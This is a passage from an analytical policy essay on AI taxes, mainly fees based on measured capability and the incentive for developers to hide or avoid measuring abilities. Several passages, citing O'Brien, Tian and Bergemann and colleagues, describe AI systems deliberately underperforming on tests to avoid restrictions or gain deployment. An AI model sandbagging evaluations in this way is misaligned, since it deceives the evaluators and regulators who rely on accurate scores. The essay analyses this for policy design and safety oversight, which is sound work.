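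For the same reason, the tax would do little to discourage dangerous abilities. Suppose one model answers routine calls and replaces 10,000 people, while another helps a small group design a biological weapon and replaces nobody. At $30,000 per job, the tax would be $300 million on the first model and zero on the second. A developer could also use AI to speed up its own research without dismissing any researchers. It might even hire more people as its business grew, and pay no tax while it built much more capable systems.

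The tax might help safety slightly by encouraging employers to keep people who check an AI system's work. But an employer could also avoid the tax by keeping someone who approves whatever the system produces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Bastani and Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to supervise it well. A supervisor who finds one error in 10,000 decisions has little reason to examine the next decision carefully, and if the tax counts only jobs, the employer owes the same amount whether or not the supervisor does so.

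## A fee set by measured capability

A tax on displaced labor would collect nothing from a model that replaced no workers, however capable it was. A fee based on test scores would depend on the ability itself, which is closer than electricity or tokens to what governments hope for and fear. Developers would also find it harder to avoid by training more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year, so a levy on training compute would be lower for next year's model than for an equally capable one today, while a capability fee would be the same for both. The fee would also apply in full to a small model trained on a large one's answers.

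Hardly anyone has proposed such a fee in detail, and no government has adopted one. The bills from Sanders, Salinas, Warner and Casar all use other measures. The most concrete design is in a June 2026 blog post by a researcher who studies how companies could pay the public for data.

### A tax on unexplained ability

The researcher argues that AI companies owe part of their profit to text, code and conversations that other people wrote. It is hard to measure how much each company relies on this material, so the government would base the tax on capability, assuming that more capable models had drawn on more of it. A company could reduce its tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise paid for.

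In the post's example, a company earns $10 billion a year in rents from a highly capable model. The government presumes that half of this came from shared data, which makes $5 billion taxable. If the company can show that half of the relevant data came from licensed or similar sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. The 50 percent is a placeholder, and more capable models would face a higher tax rate.

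To prove its case, a company would list its data sources, document how it got them, and train versions of the model without some of those sources to see which abilities disappeared. Independent auditors would check the results. The design rewards companies for revealing what they trained on, but the experiments could be expensive. At an illustrative $140 million per training run, leaving out ten sources one at a time would cost $1.4 billion. Companies would have to experiment on small models instead and assume the results applied to large ones.

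Capability is also a poor guide to data use when training methods improve. If engineers trained a better model on the same data, the government would assume that the model had drawn more heavily on the public's writing. The researcher accepts that attribution will always be imperfect and that this assumption might eventually fail, but it already looks weak for comparing models from different years.

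### Rules that use capability without charging for it

Governments and companies already use capability thresholds to decide who has extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the legal test is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", and regulators can designate a model trained with less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they decide whether a model's capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold.

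A legal duty can work with a much rougher measurement than a tax can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Using other evidence as well, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A regulator could use that judgment to decide whether a duty applied, but a tax office couldn't use it to decide whether Anthropic owed $100 million or $200 million.

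### Turning test results into one number

A fee needs comparable scores for models that have often taken different tests. Item response theory provides them by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a simple version:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. One more point of ability raises the score to 73 percent, and two points raise it to 88 percent.

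Suppose model A scores 88 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a medium one, while model B scores 73 percent on the medium test and 50 percent on a hard one. If the medium test's difficulty is 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 1. The easy test's difficulty is then −2 and the hard test's is 1. A has never taken the hard test, but the formula predicts a score of 27 percent. Real scores rarely fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties whose predictions are closest to all the scores.

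Ho and colleagues used this method to build their capability scale, and the research group Epoch AI publishes such scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Combining many tests keeps the index useful after the best models have mastered some of them. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that it also makes the scores harder to interpret, because they aren't tied to a familiar unit outside the tests. Epoch could double every score without changing what the index shows, but a fee charged per point would then double too. A law would therefore have to fix the scale, perhaps by giving two old models permanent scores.

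One company's score also depends on its rivals' results. Suppose model B had seen some of the medium test's questions in training, and would otherwise have scored 62 percent. Its true ability would be 0.5, and so would the difficulty of the hard test. B's inflated result would raise the estimated ability of a model C that scored 73 percent on the hard test from 1.5 to 2, which would increase C's fee.

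Models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally useful either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and Astra are almost tied at the top of Epoch's index, so they would owe almost the same fee, but Fable averaged 82 percent on the tasks and Astra 65 percent.

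### What an error does to the bill

Epoch's index can't yet be checked against hours or dollars, but METR's tests give an idea of how large an error might be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. These estimates have historically been off by about a factor of two in either direction, according to METR (2026). Time horizons have doubled roughly every three months since 2024. Over much of that period, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on the company's own version of the index. At these rates, a factor of two in the time horizon corresponds to about four points.

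The table applies three invented fees to a model whose true score is 156, with an error of four points either way.

| Fee | Measured at 152 | Measured at 156 | Measured at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million for each point above 150 | $40 million | $120 million | $200 million |
| $50 million at a score of 150, doubling every 4 points | $71 million | $141 million | $283 million |
| $120 million for any score of 155 or more | $0 | $120 million | $120 million |

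The doubling fee might suit a government that thinks danger grows faster than the score, but the same error costs more at the top of the scale. The flat fee is a notch, so it would be right for models far from 155 and badly wrong for some near it. Charging by the point is the safest of the three, although a four-point error would still cost or save the company $80 million. With that much at stake, the company would probably hire its own testers and appeal.

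### Charging by the hour of human work

A time horizon is easier to explain to a legislator than a point on an index. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

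Time-horizon measurements are least reliable for the most capable models, which would owe the most. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a fee of $10 million per hour could be anything from $85 million to $550 million. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later reported, in November's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

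Charging for each doubling would reduce the damage. At $50 million for every doubling above one hour, Mythos Preview would owe between $154 million and $289 million. But doublings aren't equally difficult. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data, they found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fee that started at one hour would avoid that range, but there are too few long tasks in the data to rule out a similar range above one hour.

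Revisions to capability measurements would also reopen old tax bills. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, even though the models hadn't changed. In March, METR (2026) described how correcting a modeling mistake had cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent. A tax office that had based fees on the earlier, higher results would owe refunds.

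The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who finish a task and leaves out those who fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures would raise time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR regards this trend as more important than any one model's time horizon, but a tax office needs the individual model's figure to set the fee.

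Congress could avoid some of these errors by fixing the total and dividing it among developers in proportion to their models' time horizons. Suppose it wants $100 million a year for oversight, and three developers each have one model, with time horizons of 4, 8 and 12 hours. The developers would pay $16.7 million, $33.3 million and $50 million. If all three time horizons were 2.3 times too long, the shares would be the same. Errors that affect one model more than another would still distort the shares. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

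A longer time horizon also doesn't reliably mean a more valuable model. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from vague or impossible requests, which METR's tasks exclude, but customers pay for models to handle ordinary work, including vague requests.

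### How much computing the test allows

Most tests limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, and a higher limit can produce a much higher score. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, varied the limit on a set of hacking tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI requires 80 percent success, so these figures aren't comparable with METR's. At $10 million per hour of time horizon, the fee would rise from about $20 million to $140 million.

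A low token limit affects the longest tasks most, because they need the most tokens. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour-long task takes millions. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A fee based on tests with a low limit would therefore undercharge the newest models most.

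Testers could keep raising the token limit until the score stops rising, but on some tests this would be expensive. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model leveled off within its usual token budget. On AISI's hacking tasks, the latest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's output price, that many tokens would cost up to $4,000 per attempt. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. Companies would contest a tax based on such a prediction, even though it would be adequate for a safety warning.

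A law could instead fix the budget in dollars, for example at $1,000 per task. The test would then measure what an ordinary customer can afford to do with the model. If token prices halved, testers could allow twice as many tokens, and the score and fee might rise even though the developer had changed nothing. That makes sense if the fee is meant to follow risk, since cheaper tokens also let more people use the model's abilities, but it would make the fee hard to plan for.

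### One success or every success

The law would also have to specify how often a model must succeed at a task for it to count. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR tested it on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. It would score about 67 percent if any success counted, and about 33 percent if it had to succeed every time.

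Even a model that rarely fails would score lower if it had to succeed every time. If it had a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, and its mistakes were random, it would get about 86 percent of the questions right five times in a row.

Consistent success is the better basis for a fee on economic value, because a company can't leave its accounts to a model that gets one in seven wrong. For a fee on danger, a single success may matter more, because someone using a model to break into a computer network can try again after every failure and needs to succeed only once.

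### Which version owes the fee

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, often does badly on tests that require following instructions. Testing only that version would leave out what post-training adds, such as most of the 10.5-point gain across three versions of Claude Sonnet. Under the per-point fee, a gain of that size above a score of 150 would add $210 million to the amount owed.

A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. Before METR measures a model, it tries different software on a small set of practice tasks and chooses what works. If another company later built better software, the same model could score higher. Charging the model's developer for the increase would make it pay for someone else's invention, but charging the software company would require working out how much the model and the software each contributed.

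One workable rule would be to test every model once a year with the best tools then available to the public, and use the result to set its developer's fee for the following year. A major update would need a new test. Otherwise, developers would release a weak version just before the annual test and improve it just afterward. This rule would require many more tests than anyone runs now. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and as of May 2026 it had not published time horizons for several prominent models, including GPT-5.5.

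Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system. Once a developer has published a model, other people can improve it for years, and the developer can't withdraw it. An annual fee would charge the developer for improvements it didn't make or earn anything from. A single fee at publication would be fairer, but it wouldn't cover capabilities the model gained later.

### General ability and dangerous abilities

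A general index is a poor measure of danger because averaging can hide a high score in one field. Suppose a law bases the fee on a model's average score across ten fields. Raising the model's virology score from 40 to 90 would add five points to the average, and so would raising its score in every field by five. The developer would owe the same fee for either change, even if only the first made the model much more useful for building a biological weapon.

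A separate fee on dangerous abilities would avoid this. A developer could lower that fee by leaving certain virology papers out of the training data, whereas a fee on general ability would reward it for making the model worse at everything. A separate fee would work less well for hacking, because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Either fee would also give developers a reason to prefer low test scores to accurate ones.

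The law would have to specify whether to measure abilities before or after safeguards. A model might be able to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, but have safeguards that block the explanation. Testing the model as customers receive it would give the developer credit for those safeguards, while testing it without them would better show what a thief could do with a stolen copy. A government worried about both misuse by customers and theft would need two scores and a rule for combining them.

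Even with accurate capability scores, a government wouldn't know what rate to charge. A corrective fee should equal the expected harm. If releasing a model raised the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $10 million; at 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. Today's tests can't show which probability is closer to the truth, and a rich developer could pay the smaller fee and release the model anyway. For abilities this dangerous, a government would do better to require safeguards or forbid the release.

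## Why a capability fee can reward not looking

A capability fee would also change the scores it depends on. Suppose a developer's new model can score 160 and the fee is $10 million for each point above 150, or $100 million in total. The developer could avoid paying by training a weaker model that really scores 150. It could measure 160 and report 150. Or it could run a few light tests, get 150 and stop testing.

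The tax office would receive the same number in all three cases. If the developer trained a weaker model, the low score is accurate, and a government that wanted less capable AI would get what it wanted. If the developer measured 160 and reported 150, the law can punish the lie like any other tax fraud. But if the developer stopped testing at 150, which is under-elicitation, penalties for false reports don't apply because the report is true.

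O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can selectively underperform when they recognize a test. A developer whose fee falls by $10 million for each point its model loses on the test has little reason to find out whether the model did this.

### When hiding a score pays

A simple model, invented here for illustration rather than taken from published research, shows when a developer that knows its true score would report it. For each additional point, let:

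- v be the commercial value of showing it
- p be the chance that an audit finds the truth
- s be what the developer pays for each hidden point an audit finds, including the unpaid fee
- t be the fee per point

Showing the point brings in v and costs t. Hiding it costs p × s on average. The developer therefore shows the point when:

v + p × s ≥ t

If t is $10 million, v is $4 million and p is 0.3, the fine must be at least $20 million per hidden point, twice the fee. The table gives the minimum fine for other values.

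| Commercial value of the point | 10% chance of audit | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| $8 million | $20 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $4 million | $60 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $0 | $100 million | $33.3 million | $16.7 million |

Developers would show the abilities that sell, such as coding, even without a fine. Auditors would find those abilities easily, because customers use them in the open. Few customers would pay for a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, and few would reveal that they had used one that way. The commercial value of showing that ability might even be negative, since it would bring bad publicity and demands for expensive safeguards. If v is −$5 million and the chance of an audit is 10 percent, the fine has to be $150 million per point. Developers would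 therefore start by hiding dangerous abilities that have no market. Governments would collect the fee mostly on coding and office work, while the abilities they most need to know about stayed hidden.

Developers' own safety policies already make some high scores costly. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) quote OpenAI's policy in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Under it, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If the model would earn $500 million a month, a one-month delay loses as much revenue as the fee on 50 points. Near such a threshold, the fee might be a weaker reason than the delay to prefer a low score. But the delay results in extra safeguards, whereas the fee only raises revenue. The fee would also apply to every point, even far from a threshold.

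### When a developer would rather not know

The formula assumes that the developer knows its model's true score. Suppose instead that light tests give a score of 150, and that thorough biology tests would cost $2 million and have an even chance of finding 10 more points, none of which customers would pay for. The results are worth $30 million to the developer on average, because the developer could use them to fix a dangerous model before an accident or a lawsuit. Without a fee, the developer would run the tests and gain $28 million on average.

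With the fee, a developer that tests and reports what it finds pays $50 million on average. If the law also imposes a fine of $40 million per hidden point, and the chance of an audit is 30 percent, a developer that tests and hides the result pays an average fine of $60 million. The wording of the law determines whether a developer that never tested also pays the fine.

| Developer's choice | No fine | Fine for false reports | Fine for any shortfall an audit finds |
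|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | −$22 million | −$22 million | −$22 million |
| Test and hide | +$28 million | −$32 million | −$32 million |
| Don't test | $0 | $0 | −$60 million |

With no fine, the developer tests its model and hides the result, so at least someone at the company knows about the danger. A fine for false reports makes hiding the result too expensive, so the developer doesn't test, and raising the fine to $1 billion wouldn't change that. Only a fine for any shortfall, whether or not the developer knew about it, makes testing and reporting the best choice.

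Economists found the same problem in product safety decades ago. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish to reassure them. If sellers must publish every result, customers can conclude from silence only that the seller didn't test.

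*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) concludes that, for any given amount of information, customers are better off if companies must share it. But companies learn more about their products' risks when they can keep bad results to themselves, so the public may be better off when disclosure is voluntary. The working-paper version (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) adds that the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Strict liability resembles the fine for any shortfall, because ignorance is no defense under either.

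A fine for any shortfall would also punish honest mistakes. If careful testing can miss by four points, a careful developer could face a fine of $160 million. The law could allow a four-point margin, but then a developer that knew its score was 160 could report 156 and save $40 million.

### Three formal models

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models an AI system that chooses how well to do on a test when a high score makes its deployment less likely. The system can score below its ability but not above it. Hiding h points costs it h²/2, so the first sliver costs almost nothing and each further point costs more. Each hidden point also raises the expected value of future deployment by:

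g = δ × B × ω × ν

Suppose B is what deployment is worth to the system, ν is how much each visible point reduces the chance of deployment, ω is the probability that the score becomes public, and δ is the weight the system puts on the future. If the system hides h points, its total gain is g × h − h²/2, where g = B × ν × ω × δ. Hiding slightly more adds g per point and subtracts h, so the best choice is h = g. If B is 20, ν is 0.05, ω is 1 and δ is 0.9, the system hides 0.9 points. If the score became public only half the time, it would hide 0.45. A score therefore becomes less accurate as it is more likely to be published and used.

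The same logic applies to a developer that lowers its fee by hiding points. A developer loses almost nothing by hiding a tiny part of its score, so even a small fee would lead to some hiding. If every developer hid the same number of points, the tax office could add them back. But some developers would gain more from hiding than others, and the tax office wouldn't know how much each gained. Tian also assumes that the system knows its own ability, which leaves out developers that never measured it.

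Bergemann and colleagues study a regulator that uses an AI system's test results to limit what the system may do, such as how much it may spend. A system can score below its ability on the tests, but not above it. They prove that systems will reveal their true ability only if the limit never tightens as ability rises.

In one of their examples, stronger systems have goals further from their owners'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideal limit is 0.78 for a system with an ability of 0.8, but only 0.70 for one with an ability of 1. The stronger system would fail the hardest tests on purpose to get the looser limit, so even with the tests, the regulator's best option is a single limit for everyone. If stronger systems were instead better aligned, the ideal limit would loosen as ability rose, and the regulator could do as well as if it knew everything about them.

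A capability fee on its own fails this condition, because the fee always rises with ability. It could meet the condition only if a high score also gave the developer something worth more than the fee, such as permission to sell to hospitals. The assumption that nobody can fake ability is a little too strong, since developers can train a model on test questions, but no developer would do that to pay a higher fee.

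In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a rule can withstand providers that try to game it. Their regulator sees only a model's outputs. It charges an entry fee and offers licenses that let providers earn more when the evidence is good, so a provider that expects to fail the standard would lose money by entering. They prove that such a scheme can keep out every bad provider and keep every good one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. In an experiment, a provider that mixed three forbidden patterns of results got a license from a regulator that checked only for those three patterns, but not from one that also forbade mixtures of them.

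Separate thresholds for separate dangers would break this condition. Suppose a developer owes a fee if its model scores at least 60 in biology or at least 60 in hacking. One model scores 80 in biology and 30 in hacking, and another scores 30 in biology and 80 in hacking, so each would owe the fee. A service that sent every request to one of them at random would average 55 in both fields and owe nothing, although half of its users' biology questions would reach the model that scores 80. A fee on the sum of the two scores would prevent this, because both models and the service total 110, but a model with one very dangerous ability could still have a low sum. Testers could instead count the best of several attempts, because repeated attempts would soon reach the stronger model.

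Singh and colleagues assume that providers care only about expected profit and know their models' performance. Their result, like Tian's, therefore applies to developers that hide what they know. The older research on product testing is a better guide to developers that avoid finding out how their models perform.

### Banks and factories that supplied their own figures

Banks and factories have long supplied the figures that determine their own obligations. From 2007, German regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank needed. Regulators approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

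In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of default risk for the same borrower in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower for loans where they determined the capital requirement. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

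The banks' models became less accurate under the new system, especially for loans made after the reform. The banks don't seem to have simply lowered their existing figures, because the estimate for a borrower hardly changed when the loan moved to the new system. Yet they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher. The understatement was worst at banks short of capital, and the mismatch between requirements and losses was worst where the rules gave banks the most discretion. Behn and colleagues allow for other explanations but consider it most natural that banks used their discretion to reduce their requirements.

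This is discouraging for a capability fee, because regulators had approved every model in advance, and defaults are much easier to observe than hidden abilities. But the interest rates suggest a useful check. If a developer reports that its model is weak at finding software flaws but charges security companies a high price for that service, the tax office should audit the developer. This check would not work for abilities that nobody sells.

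Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants and found that 29 percent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Plants typically paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

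For half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Because the researchers made the changes as a package, they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

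### Outside testers and rivals

The Gujarat system is a good starting point for testing AI models. A public body could choose the testers, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Computing costs wouldn't prevent this, since the 55-billion-token evaluation described earlier costs about $210,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, or about 0.2% of a $100 million fee.

Rechecking a model takes scarcer access and skill than rechecking a factory's smoke, which mostly requires an instrument and a visit. A second team would have to be at least as good at elicitation as the first, and it would need several weeks, a version of the model without safeguards and the developer's own test results. O'Brien finds that leading outside evaluators, including METR and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access to test rigorously. Dave, Truong and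 colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when developers pay them. They also report that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access, pay and when to withdraw from a case.

Secret test questions, a common safeguard, would help less under a capability fee because they mainly stop developers from inflating scores by training on the questions. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers report their best score so far, as they tend to do when high scores attract customers. Secret questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests. Under a fee, some developers would rather report their worst score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* predicts that companies will steer tests toward their own strengths, but a company facing a fee would push for questions its models answer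 badly.

Outside testing could also make developers less forthcoming. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs (2026)* studies cases where several parties can each reveal evidence. When others are likely to reveal something, each party reveals less if revealing is costly and more if hiding is costly. A capability fee makes revealing costly, while a fine makes hiding costly. The fine therefore matters even when outsiders do most of the testing.

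Rival developers can also test each other's models. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that companies have a reason to test each other's products if a violation would get a rival's product banned. This works best with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high-quality products, which fairly describes the leading AI companies. If the regulator also runs tests, competitors may test less because they can leave the work to the regulator.

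A fee per point would give rivals less reason to test each other's models, since proving that a competitor's model is better than reported would advertise it. Rivals would have more reason to test if developers divided a fixed total. In the earlier example, three developers with time horizons of 4, 8 and 12 hours share a $100 million bill. If the developer with 12 hours reports only 8, its share falls from $50 million to $40 million. The developer with 8 hours then pays $6.7 million more, and could profitably spend up to that amount to expose the false report. But if all three understated their time horizons by half, their shares would stay the same and none of them would have a reason to object.

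The government could also ask developers to predict each other's scores. In Tian's version, each party earns more if its report about itself helps predict what the others report. This can prevent large lies when abilities tend to rise together, but not small ones. Suppose a developer saves $10 million for each point it hides, but hiding h points makes the prediction worse and so loses it $2 million × h². It would gain the most by hiding 2.5 points. Doubling the penalty would reduce that to 1.25 points, but no finite penalty of this kind would reduce it to zero.

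### Minimum effort and later corrections

The law could require a minimum amount of elicitation, such as 100 attempts per task, a set number of tokens and the developer's best tools. A developer that met the requirement in good faith could then be exempt from fines for capabilities it missed. An auditor can easily count attempts and tokens, but a developer could spend them on poor prompts. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy listed how to quantify elicitation effort as an open question. It also asked how easily someone could train a model to do worse on a particular test without detection.

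Comparing a developer's effort across tests might work better than setting a fixed minimum. If a developer assigned 20 engineers and a month of computing to improving its coding scores before a launch, the law could require it to use the same methods, and a similar budget, to test for dangerous abilities. The auditor would then need only the company's records and wouldn't have to decide how much effort is enough. A developer might respond by putting less effort into its coding scores, but that would reduce its sales.

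A tax office could also correct the fee after a model had been in use for a year. If the developer had reported a score of 150 and customers' work showed that the model could score 158, the developer would owe another $80 million. Car emissions show the value of looking beyond the official test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had already measured much higher emissions on the road.

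Later correction works best for abilities that customers use openly, and developers already have the most reason to show those. Someone who used a model to design a pathogen wouldn't publish the result, and a correction after an attack would come too late. Other companies' software might also have improved the model since its launch.

Developers might report hidden abilities before anyone else finds them. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* cites research by Marinovic and Varas showing that the threat of penalties for silence can lead a manager to reveal bad news before it emerges anyway. Suppose a developer pays the ordinary $10 million per point if it reports an ability, but $40 million per point if someone else reveals it first. The developer should come forward if it thinks the chance of someone else revealing the ability is at least one in four.

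### Paying for results, or leaving them out of the fee

It makes more sense for a government to reward testing, whatever the result, than to reward reporting. Paying a developer $6 million for each point it reports, while charging $10 million per point, is the same as charging $4 million per point. In the earlier example, with a fine for false reports, a developer that tests and reports ends up $22 million worse off than one that doesn't test. A credit of slightly more than $22 million for a thorough, approved test would make testing the better choice. The government would collect $50 million in fees on average and give back almost half, even though the test costs only $2 million. Discounts for effective safeguards, or cheaper insurance, could provide part of that reward.

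Rewarding employees who report wrongdoing would help expose lies. The Internal Revenue Service already pays people who report tax evasion, and in large cases they receive 15 to 30 percent of what it collects from their reports. An employee could reveal a hidden score of 160 or an email telling staff to stop testing. But if nobody had run the tests or written such an email, the employee would have nothing to report.

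The government could avoid most of this by basing the fee only on outside testers' scores and legally barring the tax office from using anything a developer finds for itself. The developer in the example could then run its $2 million test, learn about the danger and fix it without raising its fee. It would still have a reason to make outside testing difficult, so testers would need a legal right of access to its models.

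Developers would have even less reason to avoid testing if the fee didn't depend on test scores. Laws could still require safeguards for dangerous models, which would give developers some reason to prefer low scores, but the tax wouldn't add to that reason. If the aim is to raise $100 million for oversight, a 0.1 percent tax on $100 billion of AI sales would do so without any testing.

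## Charges that fall when safety improves

A small tax on AI sales could pay for oversight without discouraging tests, but a developer would owe the same amount whether its model was safe or dangerous. A charge rewards safety spending only if the bill falls when expected harm falls:

charge = rate × probability of harm × size of harm

At a rate of 1, the charge equals the expected damage, which makes it a full corrective tax. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, so the charge is $10 million. The developer could use a cheaper model to monitor its work and stop anything dangerous. Monitoring 2 trillion tokens a year costs $3 million and halves the chance of disaster. The charge falls to $5 million, which leaves the developer $2 million better off. At a rate below 0.6, the monitor would cost more than it saves the developer in charges.

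Flat taxes would give the developer no such reward:

| Charge | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based, at a rate of 1 | $10 million | $5 million |
| $20 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, on a run of that size | $20 million | $20 million |
| 50 cents per million tokens processed, starting from 10 trillion | $5 million | $6 million |

Extra testing would raise the token tax in the same way.

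A tax on compute could still affect safety indirectly, by making AI more expensive to develop. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien summarizes a model in which competing developers divide their spending between performance and safety. If the developers are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only when safety needs a growing share of spending as AI advances. If safety gets relatively easier with scale, the tax makes AI more dangerous. The summary suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general change in price.

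A risk-based charge depends on an estimate of the risk, which a developer could lower by hiding dangerous abilities. To discourage this, the law could presume that an untested model is dangerous. If it presumed a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the developer in the example would owe $100 million until it produced evidence for a lower figure. But as with a capability fee, today's tests can't show which probability is right.

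### Michigan's fuel tanks

Charges of this kind have worked where risks are easier to estimate. In the late 1980s, federal rules required American gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to pay instead. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) explains that such funds got most of their money from a tax on fuel and typically charged owners about $100 a year per tank. The fee was the same however old or rusty the tank was, so owners saved nothing on it by installing a better one.

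By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and Michigan tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, a summary by the same researchers. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved premiums with a present value of more than $5,300 over 30 years.

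Leaks fell in every state, partly because federal standards for tanks were getting stricter. In Illinois, they fell from 5.23 a year per 100 facilities to 2.82, and in Michigan from 6.51 to 2.56. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have been about 3.5. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners responded partly by closing or replacing their worst tanks before they leaked.

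Michigan's owners might simply have reported fewer leaks, since a leak raised their premiums by 10 to 20 percent. The researchers have no direct count of unreported leaks, but they doubt this explanation. Hiding a leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day, and inspectors visited at least 30 percent of Michigan's facilities each year. Anyone buying a station would also normally test the soil, and AI regulators have no check that reliable.

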